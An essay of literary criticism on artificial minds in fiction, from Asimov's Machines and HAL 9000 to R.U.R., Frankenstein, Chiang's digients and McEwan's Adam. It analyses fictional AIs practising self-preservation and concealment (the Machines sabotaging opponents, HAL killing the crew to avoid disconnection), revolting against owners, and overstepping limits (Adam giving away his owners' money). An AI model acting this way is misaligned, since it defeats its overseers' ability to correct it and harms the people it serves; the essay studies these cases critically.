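In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the world's economy, and small things have started to go wrong. World Steel is overproducing, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output from a Spanish mercury mine has fallen. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices that people connected with these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions and wants to ban the society.

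Calvin tells him that the Machines must have intended the failures. If an executive tends to disobey, that tendency becomes part of the data, and a Machine can adjust its advice so that his disobedience produces the right result. Disobedience therefore can't explain the failures. Because the Machines work for everyone, Calvin argues, their First Law protects humanity rather than any particular person. Losing them would badly disrupt the economy and so harm humanity, which means they have to protect themselves first. They arrange minor failures that reduce their opponents' influence while harming them as little as possible. They don't explain this, because people would be unhappy to learn that humans are no longer in charge.

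By this reasoning, self-preservation moves from the bottom of the Laws to the top. In "Runaround" the Third Law only makes a robot hesitate, but a Machine that everyone depends on can treat its own survival as a duty to humanity. Calvin thinks this may be wonderful, since it will end war, while Byerley finds it horrible. Calvin admits that her explanation is a guess based on a lifetime with robots. It is also very hard to test, because people who assume that a Machine's every mistake is secretly for their own good couldn't tell if it was simply broken.

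Asimov made this change explicit 35 years later in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), where a robot formulates the Zeroth Law, which overrides the other three. Under this law, a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. A good argument for it is that the original First Law would require a robot to protect one person even if this put everyone else's survival at risk.

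Roger Clarke reports that characters in the novel also raise objections. A roboticist complains that humanity is an abstraction, since people can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. One of the robots says that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". A bystander could be fairly confident that a robot following the First Law would not attack him, but under the Zeroth Law his safety depends on the robot's forecast of humanity's future, which he cannot know or check.

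### HAL's secret

In *2001*, HAL 9000 runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter. It does not have the Three Laws, or any rule that puts human safety first. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three are in hibernation. HAL tells a television interviewer that computers of its type do not make mistakes. Later it tells Bowman that there are "some extremely odd things about this mission", and almost immediately reports that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts examine the part and find nothing wrong.

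Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod so that HAL cannot hear them discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off the life support of the three sleeping men, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way through an airlock and removes HAL's memory units while it tells him that it is afraid. He then learns from a recorded briefing that the mission is to investigate evidence of intelligent life beyond Earth, and that nobody on board except HAL knew this during the voyage.

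The film provides no more than this, so a viewer can conclude either that the secret drove HAL to murder or that HAL made an ordinary error and then defended itself. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay mainly about HAL's guilt, Dennett (2020) finds the claim of infallibility implausible. HAL's designers gave it heuristic methods, which save time by taking small risks and are bound to fail occasionally. If so, the false alarm about the antenna may need no deeper explanation.

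In his novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, attributes HAL's behaviour to a conflict between "truth, and concealment of truth". Its makers designed it to give accurate information, but the mission's planners told it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men it worked with every day. HAL starts to make mistakes and, like a neurotic, cannot recognise them as symptoms. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), the scientist who trained HAL reaches the same diagnosis.

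The conflict explains HAL's mistakes better than it explains the killings. In the passages of the novel that Dennett quotes, HAL acts after being threatened with disconnection, which it sees as an unthinkable loss of consciousness, and it has orders to continue the mission alone in an extreme emergency. These further motives would have been dangerous even in a computer with no secrets. But killing the crew would also have ended the original conflict, since nobody would be left to inform or deceive. Herbie is similarly caught between speaking and staying silent, but the First Law prevents it from getting rid of the people who cause the problem, so it breaks down.

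HAL's two instructions didn't have to conflict. Human officers often keep secrets without lying, by saying that there are matters they can't discuss. The planners could have let HAL do the same, though this would have revealed to Bowman and Poole that there was a secret, or they could have told the crew the truth. They seem to have assumed that a computer would find concealment as easy as people do.

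### The Laws as real ethics

The Laws have had admirers outside fiction. Joseph Engelberger, who built an early industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. But Roger Clarke treats the stories as a thought experiment in design and concludes that the Laws would not reliably control real machines.

The Laws cannot prevent harm that a robot does not foresee. In one of Asimov's plots, someone has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it, and neither robot knows that it is helping to poison anyone. A designer could also define "human" by skin colour or accent, which would leave the robot free to injure everybody else without breaking a Law. If someone threatened to kill himself unless a robot hurt another person, the First Law would forbid both refusing and agreeing.

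Clarke tries adding the rules that are implicit in Asimov's plots. For example, a robot must not act unless the Laws govern it, and must not help to build a robot that is free of them. Each addition closes a gap but makes the list longer and more legalistic, so the Laws lose the simplicity that made them attractive. He expects that any real attempt to agree on such rules would produce generalities too vague to program.

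In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objects that the Laws may be unjust to the robot. Her example is Andrew, the robot hero of Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), who carves wood, earns money and wins his freedom in court but still has to follow the Laws. When bullies order him to undress and take himself apart, the Second Law compels him to obey and the First prevents him from fighting back. A human friend has to rescue him. Anderson argues that Andrew has most or all of the qualities that philosophers require for moral rights, so it is wrong to make him a slave.

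She also argues, there and in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011), that in this story Asimov rejected the Laws as a basis for machine ethics. The story does show clearly that the Laws are cruel, but Asimov kept using them in his novels of the 1980s, so he can't have rejected them as a premise for fiction. Part of the objection to the Laws holds even for a robot without rights, because a law that requires obedience to any human would let a stranger order somebody's expensive machine to destroy itself.

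The Laws also make the robot responsible for safety, although people make the important decisions in these stories. The manufacturer strengthened Speedy's Third Law, the government removed half of the Nestors' First Law, and officials told HAL to keep a secret. Under ordinary product law, the owner or manufacturer would be responsible for such choices. A rule requiring them to test a robot before using it near people would have prevented more of the trouble than a fourth law for robots.

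Asimov's defenders can reply that he devised the Laws to produce plots, and Roger Clarke agrees that they were primarily a literary device. This is a good defence of Asimov, because a writer needs rules that sound complete but still leave room for disaster. An engineer would want to avoid such rules. A real machine that followed the Laws would have the same gaps, with no author to ensure that the people around it survive, as Powell does.

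## Servants with a will of their own

In the 1923 English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the robots understand what their owners want, do it for years, and then refuse. No badly worded order or conflict between rules causes the refusal, and the factory has built in nothing like Asimov's Laws to stop them.

### A worker with nothing to want

Old Rossum, a physiologist, tries to make a real human being to prove that God is no longer necessary. After ten years he produces a man who lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, finds this absurd and asks what a worker could do without. He leaves out feeling happy, playing the piano and going for walks, because none of these helps a worker weave or count. Harry Domin, the factory's general manager, says the best worker is the cheapest, "the one whose requirements are the smallest". A robot now costs $150, down from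 $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen.

Helena Glory comes to the factory on behalf of the Humanity League, which wants to free the robots and pay them wages. She mistakes Domin's typist, Sulla, for a woman, and he offers to have Sulla cut open to prove she is a robot. Sulla agrees. She knows she would "cease to move", but she cannot tell whether she is afraid of death. Hallemeier, who runs the robots' psychological training, thinks wages would be wasted on them because nothing pleases them.

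If Hallemeier is right, the robots are safe because a being that wants nothing has no reason to disobey. But it also has no reason to look after itself, and the robots keep breaking their fingers in machinery. Dr Gall, the head of the experimental department, is therefore developing nerves that will let them feel pain, "for industrial reasons". He admits that pain won't make the robots happier, but to reduce breakages he has to give them something they will try to avoid.

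### Radius refuses

Ten years later, Helena has married Domin, and robots do much of the world's work and fighting. When American workers smashed the robots that were replacing them, people gave the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments then turned robots into soldiers, and in one occupied territory robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians. Helena assumes that a commander ordered this, which would mean that the robots were following orders when they did some of the worst killing in the play.

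Radius has a better brain than the other robots. Helena has put him in the library, hoping he will read everything and show the world that robots are people's equals. One morning he smashes some statues and refuses to work. She offers him authority over other robots, but he wants it over people, and he would rather go to the stamping mill than have a master. Gall pricks his hand with a needle and tells him the mill will be terribly painful. Radius trembles and his heart flutters until Gall withdraws the threat. Unlike Sulla, who had neither a wish nor a clear fear, Radius has both, and his wish is strong enough that he risks what he fears.

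Gall later confesses that he has been secretly altering some of the robots for three years, mainly by increasing their "irritability", or sensitivity. Helena had asked him to give them souls, and this was as close as he could get. She thought robots who were a little more human could not hate people, but Domin replies that "nobody can hate man more than man."

Gall believes his change caused the revolt. Busman, the business manager, disagrees, because Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million. But a few hundred leaders may have been enough, and Radius is one of them.

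The robots had also shown signs of refusing earlier. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) describes the teeth-grinding fits of Robot's Cramp as a side effect of the pain nerves. But Gall is still working on the nerves when the managers first tell Helena about the cramp. She guesses that the fits might be a kind of revolt. If she is right, young Rossum never fully removed the robots' will, and Gall only strengthened what was left. Čapek doesn't say which explanation is correct.

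### Who is to blame

The robots' manifesto orders them to kill every man and woman, preserve the factories and go back to work. While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about who is to blame. Hallemeier blames only the robots, and Gall blames the Europeans who taught them to fight. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone in the room, himself included, for destroying humanity for the sake of profit and progress.

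Busman says the management never had much choice because demand controls output, and he is partly right. Women had stopped having children, and the universities petitioned for limits on robot production to save humanity from extinction. The shareholders refused, governments wanted more soldiers, and manufacturers went on ordering robots because their competitors had them. But Domin was planning to expand production even after the revolt began. He meant to build a factory in every country and teach each nation's robots to hate those of other nations, so that they could never unite again.

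Domin says he never worked for dividends, and that he hated poverty and wanted to free people from degrading work. But he wanted to turn humanity into an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". His ideal of freedom depends on the robots' servitude, which Helena came to the island to abolish.

Helena's kindness does much harm. She asks Gall to change the robots, saves Radius from the stamping mill, and later stops a manager from shooting him. She also burns the only two copies of the formula for making robots, because she wants the factory to close and children to be born again. The managers had planned to trade the formula for their lives, but they had hidden both the revolt and this plan from her so that she wouldn't worry. Busman tries to buy the robots off with half a billion in cash, and dies when he touches the fence his colleagues have electrified.

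The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands, and then they go on working. In a year they mine a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles, until they have no room for what they have made. They meant the goods for future generations, but without the formula for making robots there won't be any, and eight million robots have already died. When Alquist asks why they killed everyone, Radius tells him to read history, because anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate. Radius could have learned roughly this in Helena's library, but it is a poor excuse for killing people who had never given a robot an order.

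In the first act, a robot agrees to take Sulla to the dissecting room and cannot tell whether he would be sorry for her. In the last scene, Alquist threatens to dissect one of two young robots there, Primus and a second Helena. Each offers to die in the other's place, and Primus threatens to kill Alquist. Alquist concludes from their disobedience that life will begin again, and calls them Adam and Eve. So the power to refuse leads to both the extermination of humanity and the play's one hopeful event.

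Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* reports that Čapek told the London *Saturday Review* that the play's "comedy of science" was that people had lost control of something they had thought up. In the same magazine, he complained that critics such as George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton had paid too much attention to the robots. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes him as saying he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". He also called the play a comedy of truth, because Domin, Alquist, Helena and even the robots are all partly right.

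In a newspaper column, Čapek (1935) described the rebels as robots "striving for a soul" and said he had written about them to protest against his age's superstitious faith in machines. He had been less sympathetic in a letter, quoted by Higbie, to the actress who later became his wife. In it he called the robots "dull mechanisms" and feared that somebody might lead ignorant masses of people in the same way. He also said he had despaired at his original ending, in which the robots simply won.

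English-speaking audiences also saw a simplified version of the rebels. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, points out that Paul Selver's translation leaves out a robot called Damon, whom she considers central to the play's philosophy. The Radius of the English version combines two characters.

### AM's hatred

Unlike Radius, the computer AM in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) wants something that it cannot get. Three great powers build underground computers to run a war that has become too complicated for people. One computer becomes conscious, joins with the others and kills everyone except four men and a woman. It has kept these five alive for 109 years to torture them.

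Ted, one of the five survivors, explains that the builders gave AM a mind by accident. It can think and create, but because it was built for war, it can use those abilities for nothing else. As Ted puts it, "AM could not wander, AM could not wonder, AM could not belong." AM is just as trapped after killing its makers, and the five are the only people left for it to punish. When Ted kills the others to end their suffering, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself. His mind still works, so he is now trapped in much the same way as AM.

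Domin could have offered Radius a share of power, but probably no offer would have satisfied AM. The only real precaution would have been not to create such a mind, and its builders didn't know they were creating one. Ted's explanation accounts for AM's misery better than its cruelty, since plenty of prisoners suffer without becoming torturers. Ted is also an unreliable witness. He insists that he is the only one whose mind AM has not altered, but his suspicion of the others suggests that he is wrong.

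### Dihal's argument

Gall's alterations were deliberate and AM's consciousness was an accident, so both stories leave open the possibility of building a capable servant without a will. In a lecture on why people imagine AI in such extreme terms, the Cambridge scholar Dihal argues that this is harder than it looks. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. People want artificial servants that can do what people do.
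2. To do these things, the servants need humanlike qualities.
3. Those qualities include the autonomy to refuse.
4. The servant people hope for is therefore one they cannot count on.

The first premise is true of only some hopes. Young Rossum's customers want cloth and clean streets, and don't care whether the worker can also play the piano. But people also hope for artificial nurses, advisers and friends. Someone who wants a friend usually wants to be liked, which would mean little if the friend had no choice.

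The second premise is false for much skilled work. Endersby describes a spinning machine called the "Iron Man", which British mill owners installed in the 1830s to end strikes. One admirer wrote that it seemed to have the "thought, feeling, and tact of the experienced workman". It reproduced a skilled worker's feel for the tension of the thread, so the owners got that skill from a machine that could not want higher pay or resent being refused it. This does not show that a machine could replace a nurse in the same way, because her patients may want her to care about them.

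The third premise faces the most serious objection, because ability need not bring independent wishes. "Autonomy" can mean working without detailed instructions, or it can mean choosing one's own goals. A servant who runs a household needs only the first kind. Williamson's humanoids can run a whole planet, but they never question their directive. Čapek's robots also count against the premise. Domin credits them with "an enormously developed intelligence" long before Gall alters any of them, yet Sulla, one of the robots, would let someone dissect her even though she knows four languages.

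One reply, suggested by Gall's pain nerves, is that a servant that has to work for years without supervision is more useful if it avoids damage, notices when things go wrong and keeps trying to put them right. Each of these abilities gives it something like an interest of its own, which an order could one day threaten. Asimov's Third Law gives robots such an interest but ranks it below obedience, so having one need not lead to revolt. It may therefore be difficult, though not necessarily impossible, to make a useful servant without independent wishes.

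Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. Surgeons and bus drivers can refuse to work, yet people count on them because they have pay, professional pride and other reasons to turn up. The robots in *R.U.R.* have no such reasons, so once they can refuse, only fear stops them. The argument shows only that people cannot count on a servant who is free to refuse and gains nothing by serving. People could solve this by paying the servant, which would make it an employee, or by making a servant that enjoys the work.

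### Made to enjoy serving

Douglas Adams took this second solution to an extreme in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980). A large animal comes to the diners' table, introduces itself as the dish of the day and recommends its shoulder. It was bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so. Arthur Dent, a visitor from Earth, is horrified and asks for a green salad. Another diner replies that it is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten, and the animal cheerfully leaves to shoot itself.

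Sulla accepts death because she has no preferences, but Adams's animal strongly wants to be eaten. The diners are giving it what it wants, so it has no motive to revolt. Dent's companions also seem to have the stronger argument, since he eats meat at home from animals that never agreed to be eaten.

Other writers have used the idea seriously. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions Poul Anderson's "The Master Key" (1964) and Lloyd Biggle Jr's *The World Menders* (1971), in which aliens appear to keep slaves. The apparent slaves turn out to be intelligent domestic animals that it would be wrong to free. An author can make this true in a story, but real slave owners falsely told themselves the same thing about people, so a character who hears it from an owner has good reason to doubt it.

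The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that it can be permissible to make robots that want to do our chores, even if they are persons. His later essay *Designing People to Serve* (2012) describes an artificial person who loves doing laundry. Nobody forces this person to work, and the work makes their life go well by their own standards. One objection is that somebody else chose those standards. Petersen replies that nobody chooses their own basic desires. Human desires come from evolution and upbringing, and people still count them as their own.

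He can also explain why this differs from Underhill's case in "With Folded Hands". Underhill had plans that the humanoids' surgery would destroy, but the launderer has never wanted to do anything except laundry, so creating the launderer takes nothing away from them.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They discuss Adams's animal and imagine a conscious spacecraft designed to want to die on a mission into the sun. They argue that an artificial mind with the same moral standing as a human should have enough self-respect to value its own life properly, and should be free to examine and perhaps reject the values its makers gave it. A designer who leaves out these abilities has made a person who cannot see that they are being exploited.

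The demand for self-respect seems to rule out Adams's animal, which gives up its life to be somebody's dinner, but not necessarily the launderer, since self-respecting people do laundry for a living. The demand for freedom is harder for Petersen to meet. His defence depends on the servant wanting the work, so an owner would have to release a launderer who came to hate it. But if the maker has ensured that the launderer can never change their mind, the launderer's contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them.

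This partly restores Dihal's conclusion. A willing servant might one day refuse unless it is unable to reconsider, and that inability should trouble its owner. A servant that can reconsider might still be reliable enough, just as very few parents stop loving their children even though they are free to.

### Revolt as a story about slavery and labour

Many critics think that stories of robot revolt are really about people. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the labour that serfs owed their lords in the Austro-Hungarian empire. Endersby compares Radius in the library to slaves whose owners tried to stop them from learning to read, in case they learned about human rights. Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* compares the revolts in *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels with the history of slave revolts. It argues that intelligent machines, like human slaves,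 might be justified in trying to break free, and that this question arises only when machines replace minds, not just muscles.

In *Blade Runner*, the Tyrell corporation makes replicants, artificial people who are stronger than humans, for military, industrial and sexual slavery on other planets, according to *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023). The replicants who rebel show more empathy than the humans do.

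The reading also explains why owners in these stories are so often surprised. Domin has let about a hundred missionaries, anarchists and other reformers speak to the robots, and because the robots never reacted, he concludes that they have nothing to say. He sounds like a slaveholder who takes silence for contentment. Gall sounds like one too when he treats the revolt as ingratitude. On learning that Radius leads the rebels, he asks whether anyone thinks a robot can be grateful, as if Radius owed them for sparing his life.

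Audiences in the 1920s saw the connection with labour at once, but disagreed about whose side to take. Higbie found that mainstream reviewers usually sided with the managers. John Corbin of *The New York Times* saw the robots as stunted, mechanised human beings who threatened civilisation, and one of the paper's readers thought the play showed the danger of giving workers libraries. Union writers were more likely to side with the robots. The electrical workers' journal cheerfully summarised the plot as robots forming a union and taking over the world. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the radical Industrial Workers of the World, took the people the robots kill to be the ruling class.

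In other American stories, the masters win. (Roughly) Daily quotes the historian Dustin Abnet, who found that the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s had white men restoring their authority over robots "who should be their slaves". Obedient robots can also recall slavery. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* compares the nursemaid in Asimov's "Robbie" (1940) to the loyal black "Mammy" of *Gone with the Wind*. Tassanyi (2025) argues in *Robot as a Stranger*, a dissertation on robots as a literary minority, that even Asimov's Andrew wins acceptance only by taking on human traits.

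Knuuti's version leaves out a large part of the plot, in which the robots replace human workers, then shoot them on behalf of governments, and finally kill the rest along with their employers. Čapek's robots stand for both workers and the machines that take workers' jobs, and a reader who sees only the first meaning will miss what happens to the workers who are replaced. Higbie notes that the second meaning became more important in the 1930s, when mass unemployment spread and artists increasingly drew robots as metal machines.

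The slavery reading fits AM less well. Its makers did use it, but it suffers mainly because of what it is, and freeing it would not give it a life outside its circuits. The comparison with slavery also doesn't explain how a robot that begins with no wishes acquires one, which is the question Gall and Busman disagree about. Human slaves already wanted their freedom, so nobody needed to explain where that wish came from.

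## Characters formed by upbringing and experience

An artificial being that can learn can acquire wishes that nobody gave it, because its maker decides only how it starts. What it learns changes how it behaves, which changes how others treat it and so what it learns next. Two such beings that start out identical can therefore develop different characters.

In Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients", talking software animals that live in a virtual world, and sells them as pets. Two of its pandas, Marco and Polo, have the same genome. Marco was two years old when the company started Polo, who treated him as an older brother, and Marco is now the more outgoing and Polo the more cautious. Digients can also learn things nobody intended to teach them. An owner praises her digient, Natasha, for hugging another digient who has fallen over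 and is crying. Natasha then pushes someone else over, hugs him and looks up for more praise.

### Rejection in *Frankenstein*

The title page of Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* quotes Adam's complaint to God from Milton's *Paradise Lost*: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" The creature reads the poem and tells Victor Frankenstein that he ought to have been Victor's Adam but has become the fallen angel. In the 1931 film, he can barely speak. Readers of the novel are often surprised to find him sensitive and articulate, according to ANU Reporter, the Australian National University's magazine. A large part of the book is his speech in his own defence.

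The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* says that he was "benevolent and good" until misery made him a fiend. His maker, Victor Frankenstein, ran away from him on the night he came to life. The creature lived on berries in a forest, then hid beside a cottage, where he learned to speak by listening to the family inside and secretly gathered firewood for them. He eventually introduced himself to the blind father, but the man's son, Felix, came home and beat him. Later he saved a girl from drowning, and the man with her shot him.

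In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature meets a small boy near Geneva and decides to bring him up as a friend, reasoning that a child is too young to have learned a horror of deformity. But the boy's upbringing has already taught him about ogres, and he screams that the creature is one and wants to eat him. When the boy says that his father is M. Frankenstein, the creature strangles him.

Percy Shelley, the novelist's husband, summed up the moral in a review: "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked." He called the effect irresistible, but the novel doesn't support so strong a claim. After killing the boy, the creature takes a portrait the child was wearing and hides it in the dress of a passing servant, Justine, so that a court will hang her for the murder. Many people suffer rejection without doing anything like this. The creature seems unsure how much choice he had. Standing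 over Victor's body, he says in a single sentence that he "had no choice" but to adapt to evil and that he had "willingly chosen" it.

The creature is also pleading for a favour, and he is the only witness to most of his good deeds. But rejection explains his crimes better than a defect in how Victor made him, because nothing he does before the beating is cruel. Victor still shares the blame, even for what strangers did, because they attacked the creature for his appearance, which Victor had designed.

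Victor listens to the creature's history on a glacier above Chamonix and feels for the first time that he ought to have made him happy before complaining of his wickedness. Mary Shelley's 1831 revision weakened this point by making it harder to blame Victor for neglecting his duty. According to the notes in an online edition of Shelley, Victor's own pride is at fault in the 1818 text, while in the revision he is at the mercy of fate or chance.

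### The unfinished companion

The creature's defence includes a prediction, that he will be virtuous again if he is happy. He asks Victor to make him a female companion as ugly as himself, and promises that the two of them will live on acorns and berries in the wilds of South America. Victor agrees and sets up a laboratory in a hut in the Orkneys. One evening, with the work well advanced, he starts to wonder what she will be like. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

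1. He doesn't know what character she will have, and she might be far more malignant than her mate.
2. She will probably be able to reason, so she might reject a promise that the creature made before she existed.
3. If the two have children, their descendants might endanger the whole human race.
4. He has no right to impose such a danger on future generations for his own benefit.
5. He must therefore not finish her.

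He looks up, sees the creature grinning at the window, and tears the companion to pieces.

Without the premise about descendants, this argument would also rule out having children. No parents know what character their child will have. Any child may grow up to reject promises others made on its behalf, and a few become murderers. Parents also usually have children partly for their own benefit, yet very few people conclude that parenthood is wrong.

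Victor could fairly reply that parents take a much smaller risk, because they know from experience that most children do not grow up to kill and that other people can restrain the ones who do. He has only one earlier creature to judge by, and it has strangled a child, moves faster than any man and lives comfortably in ice caves. But Victor abandoned that creature on its first night, so its history is weak evidence of how a creature with someone to look after it would turn out, and he never considers raising the companion.

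Victor is also too quick to infer the female creature's wickedness from her independence. If she refused to go to South America, that would show only that the male creature could not promise on her behalf. A perfectly good person might object to spending her life in the wilderness with a stranger. Victor could have prevented descendants by making her infertile, although that would have been another decision about her life made without her.

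Victor considers only the danger of finishing the creature's companion. The creature has already threatened to make him miserable if he refuses, and goes on to murder his closest friend and then, on their wedding night, his bride. Giving in to threats may be bad policy, but a man who claims to be protecting others should consider the people his refusal puts at risk. His argument is more convincing in a narrower form, that nobody should start a population others could not restrain, relying only on a promise someone else made for it. This argument does not apply to parents having a child, since they are not starting such a population.

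On his deathbed, Victor says he was bound to secure the creature's happiness, but his duty to other people came first because more happiness and misery were at stake. This might justify destroying the companion, but it does not excuse Victor's original desertion of the creature, since looking after him would probably have been better for everyone.

### Raising the digients

In Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, the people who make artificial minds stay with them. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains the digital creatures called digients at Blue Gamma, and Derek Brooks designs their faces and bodies. The company believes that experience is the best teacher, so it sells digients that know almost nothing and leaves the teaching to its customers. It tries to influence how they turn out through selective breeding. When a digient seems especially resentful, Ana flags it, and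 the company leaves its genome out of the next generation.

Unlike a parent, Blue Gamma can also undo bad behaviour by restoring a digient from a saved copy. Just before the launch, a lion cub called Lolly repeats a swear word picked up from a trainer. One of the founders has the staff restore all the digients to copies from three days earlier, which erases the digients' memory of the first time they rolled down a hill. Later, a customer twice restores a digient that has become disobedient, and the disobedience comes back both times. Ana replies that this is probably a stage many digients go through, and that a digient whose owner keeps restoring it will never get any older.

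Blue Gamma still misjudges its product, though nothing dramatic happens. As the digients leave infancy, they become too demanding for most customers, who suspend them. The company tries a breed meant to stay docile forever, but sells too few and closes. Ana adopts a digient called Jax, and Derek adopts two called Marco and Polo.

Researchers then try to do without parents. They put copies of literate digients on private islands full of books and educational software, and run the islands much faster than real time in the hope of producing a civilisation. The digients go to their lessons out of habit for a while, then forget their skills and treat every object as a toy. The researchers decide that something is missing from the genome of Origami, the breed they mostly used. Derek blames the researchers, because he thinks a mind needs other minds to raise it. Both explanations may be partly right,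 since half of the Origami digients later stop developing even with owners to teach them.

Ana comes to believe that experience is "algorithmically incompressible", a term computer scientists use for data that no shorter set of instructions can reproduce. She concludes that it takes twenty years to teach the common sense that comes from twenty years of being in the world.

The story bears this out only in part. Blue Gamma runs its newborn digients at high speed, and they get through several months of learning to see and move in about a week. Later lessons take longer because those lessons need people, who live at ordinary speed. Copying is an even more obvious shortcut. Once somebody has spent twenty years raising one digient, a company could sell a million copies of it the next day. Ana responds with the moral argument that each copy would still have lived a lifetime, with its own hopes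 and disappointments, and would deserve some respect.

### Who pays for them

Treating the digients with respect is expensive. After their virtual world merges with a newer one, their software won't run in the new one, and the twenty or so remaining owners can't afford to have programmers rewrite it. The digients live in a private copy of the old world, where the shopping malls and stadiums are almost empty. Ana shows them to Exponential Appliances, a maker of household robots that hopes to develop a superhuman intelligence. One of its representatives asks whether Jax would like to be a legal person. Ana admits that he mostly would, which ends the discussion because the company wants products, not employees. The years of attention that gave Jax his judgement and creativity also taught him to think of himself as a person, so Exponential can't have those abilities without the sense of personhood.

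A sex-doll company called Binary Desire offers to pay for the whole conversion in exchange for the right to sell copies of the digients. It would adjust each copy's desires until the copy fell in love with a particular customer. Ana objects that the digients would have no choice about what they enjoyed. Marco disagrees and tells Derek that Blue Gamma made him like everything he likes now. Unlike Petersen's launderer, Marco already has other tastes and plans, some of which the copy would lose, but he can also accept or refuse beforehand.

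It isn't clear that Marco is old enough to decide. When Derek tells him he is not ready to run his own affairs, Marco asks whether being ready means always agreeing with Derek. Ana would want a digient to have had a job and a romantic relationship before agreeing to something so permanent. This is sensible, but a digient shut in an empty world can have neither, so under her rule Marco would remain a child until someone found the money to let him out.

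Derek signs the contract. Marco's arguments have partly persuaded him, but he also wants to save Ana from taking a job that would require her to wear a drug patch to make her fond of another company's charmless digients. He is in love with her and knows that signing will probably ruin his chances. Ana believes he has sold Marco, although the sale also gives Jax the wider world he needs.

Tangent Online's review of *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* describes the novella as essentially about taking responsibility for our own creations and inclinations. Victor clearly should not have run away from his creature. Ana and Derek have stayed with the digients for more than ten years, and they still disagree about whether they owe them protection or the freedom to make mistakes. Blue Gamma created beings that could live and develop indefinitely, and paid for them by selling virtual pet food. Chiang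 thus gives makers a duty that Victor never had to consider, which is to have some plan for supporting such beings after the customers lose interest.

### Honesty without exceptions

Some artificial minds in fiction behave unexpectedly even though they have not been neglected. In Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* (2019), set in an alternative 1982 London, Charlie spends his inheritance on Adam, one of the first 25 convincing artificial humans. Charlie and his neighbour Miranda, who becomes his girlfriend, each choose half of the settings for Adam's personality. Adam falls in love with Miranda, writes haiku for her, and earns the couple a lot of money by trading online.

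A man named Gorringe raped Miranda's friend Mariam, who made Miranda promise to tell nobody and later killed herself. In revenge, Miranda slept with Gorringe and then falsely accused him of raping her, and he went to prison. After Adam learns all this and hears Gorringe confess to raping Mariam, he sends the police the evidence against both Gorringe and Miranda. He also gives the trading profits to charity, though Charlie and Miranda were counting on them to buy a house. Charlie smashes Adam's head with a hammer. Miranda goes to prison, which endangers the couple's plan to adopt a neglected small boy.

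Adam understands the situation, including what Miranda will lose. He loves her, but he makes no exceptions to honesty and fairness for people he loves. A scrupulous human lodger might have shocked Adam's owners in the same way. They would probably have said that they wanted an honest companion, but they had never told Adam which exceptions they expected, perhaps because they had never noticed making any.

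Adam has a case against Miranda, because Gorringe went to prison for a crime he had not committed, and courts can't work if witnesses decide for themselves who deserves a conviction. Giving away the money is harder to defend. Adam earned it with Charlie's savings, and honesty does not require anyone to give away another person's property. Adam's actions also harm the boy, who has lied to nobody.

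Alan Turing, who is still alive in the novel, tells Charlie that nobody yet knows how to teach a machine when a lie is harmless or kind. If so, the manufacturer should have found out how Adam would apply his principles to the people around him before selling him. Turing also condemns Charlie for destroying Adam with a hammer. He does not think buying Adam gave Charlie the right to destroy a mind because its conscience was inconvenient.

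### Klara's theory of the sun

Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered companion for Josie, a seriously ill teenager. Klara wants Josie to get better, as the people around her do, and tries to achieve this by sabotaging a roadworks machine.

In *Klara and the Sun*, Klara forms her beliefs about the Sun in the shop where she waits for a buyer. Sunlight gives her strength. From the window she sees a beggar and his dog lie motionless all day, apparently dead, and sees them alive the next morning in bright sunshine. She also sees a machine pour out so much smoke that it darkens the street for days. She concludes that the Sun can heal people and must hate the machine. Later, in a barn where the Sun seems to go down to rest, she offers to destroy the machine if he will cure Josie.

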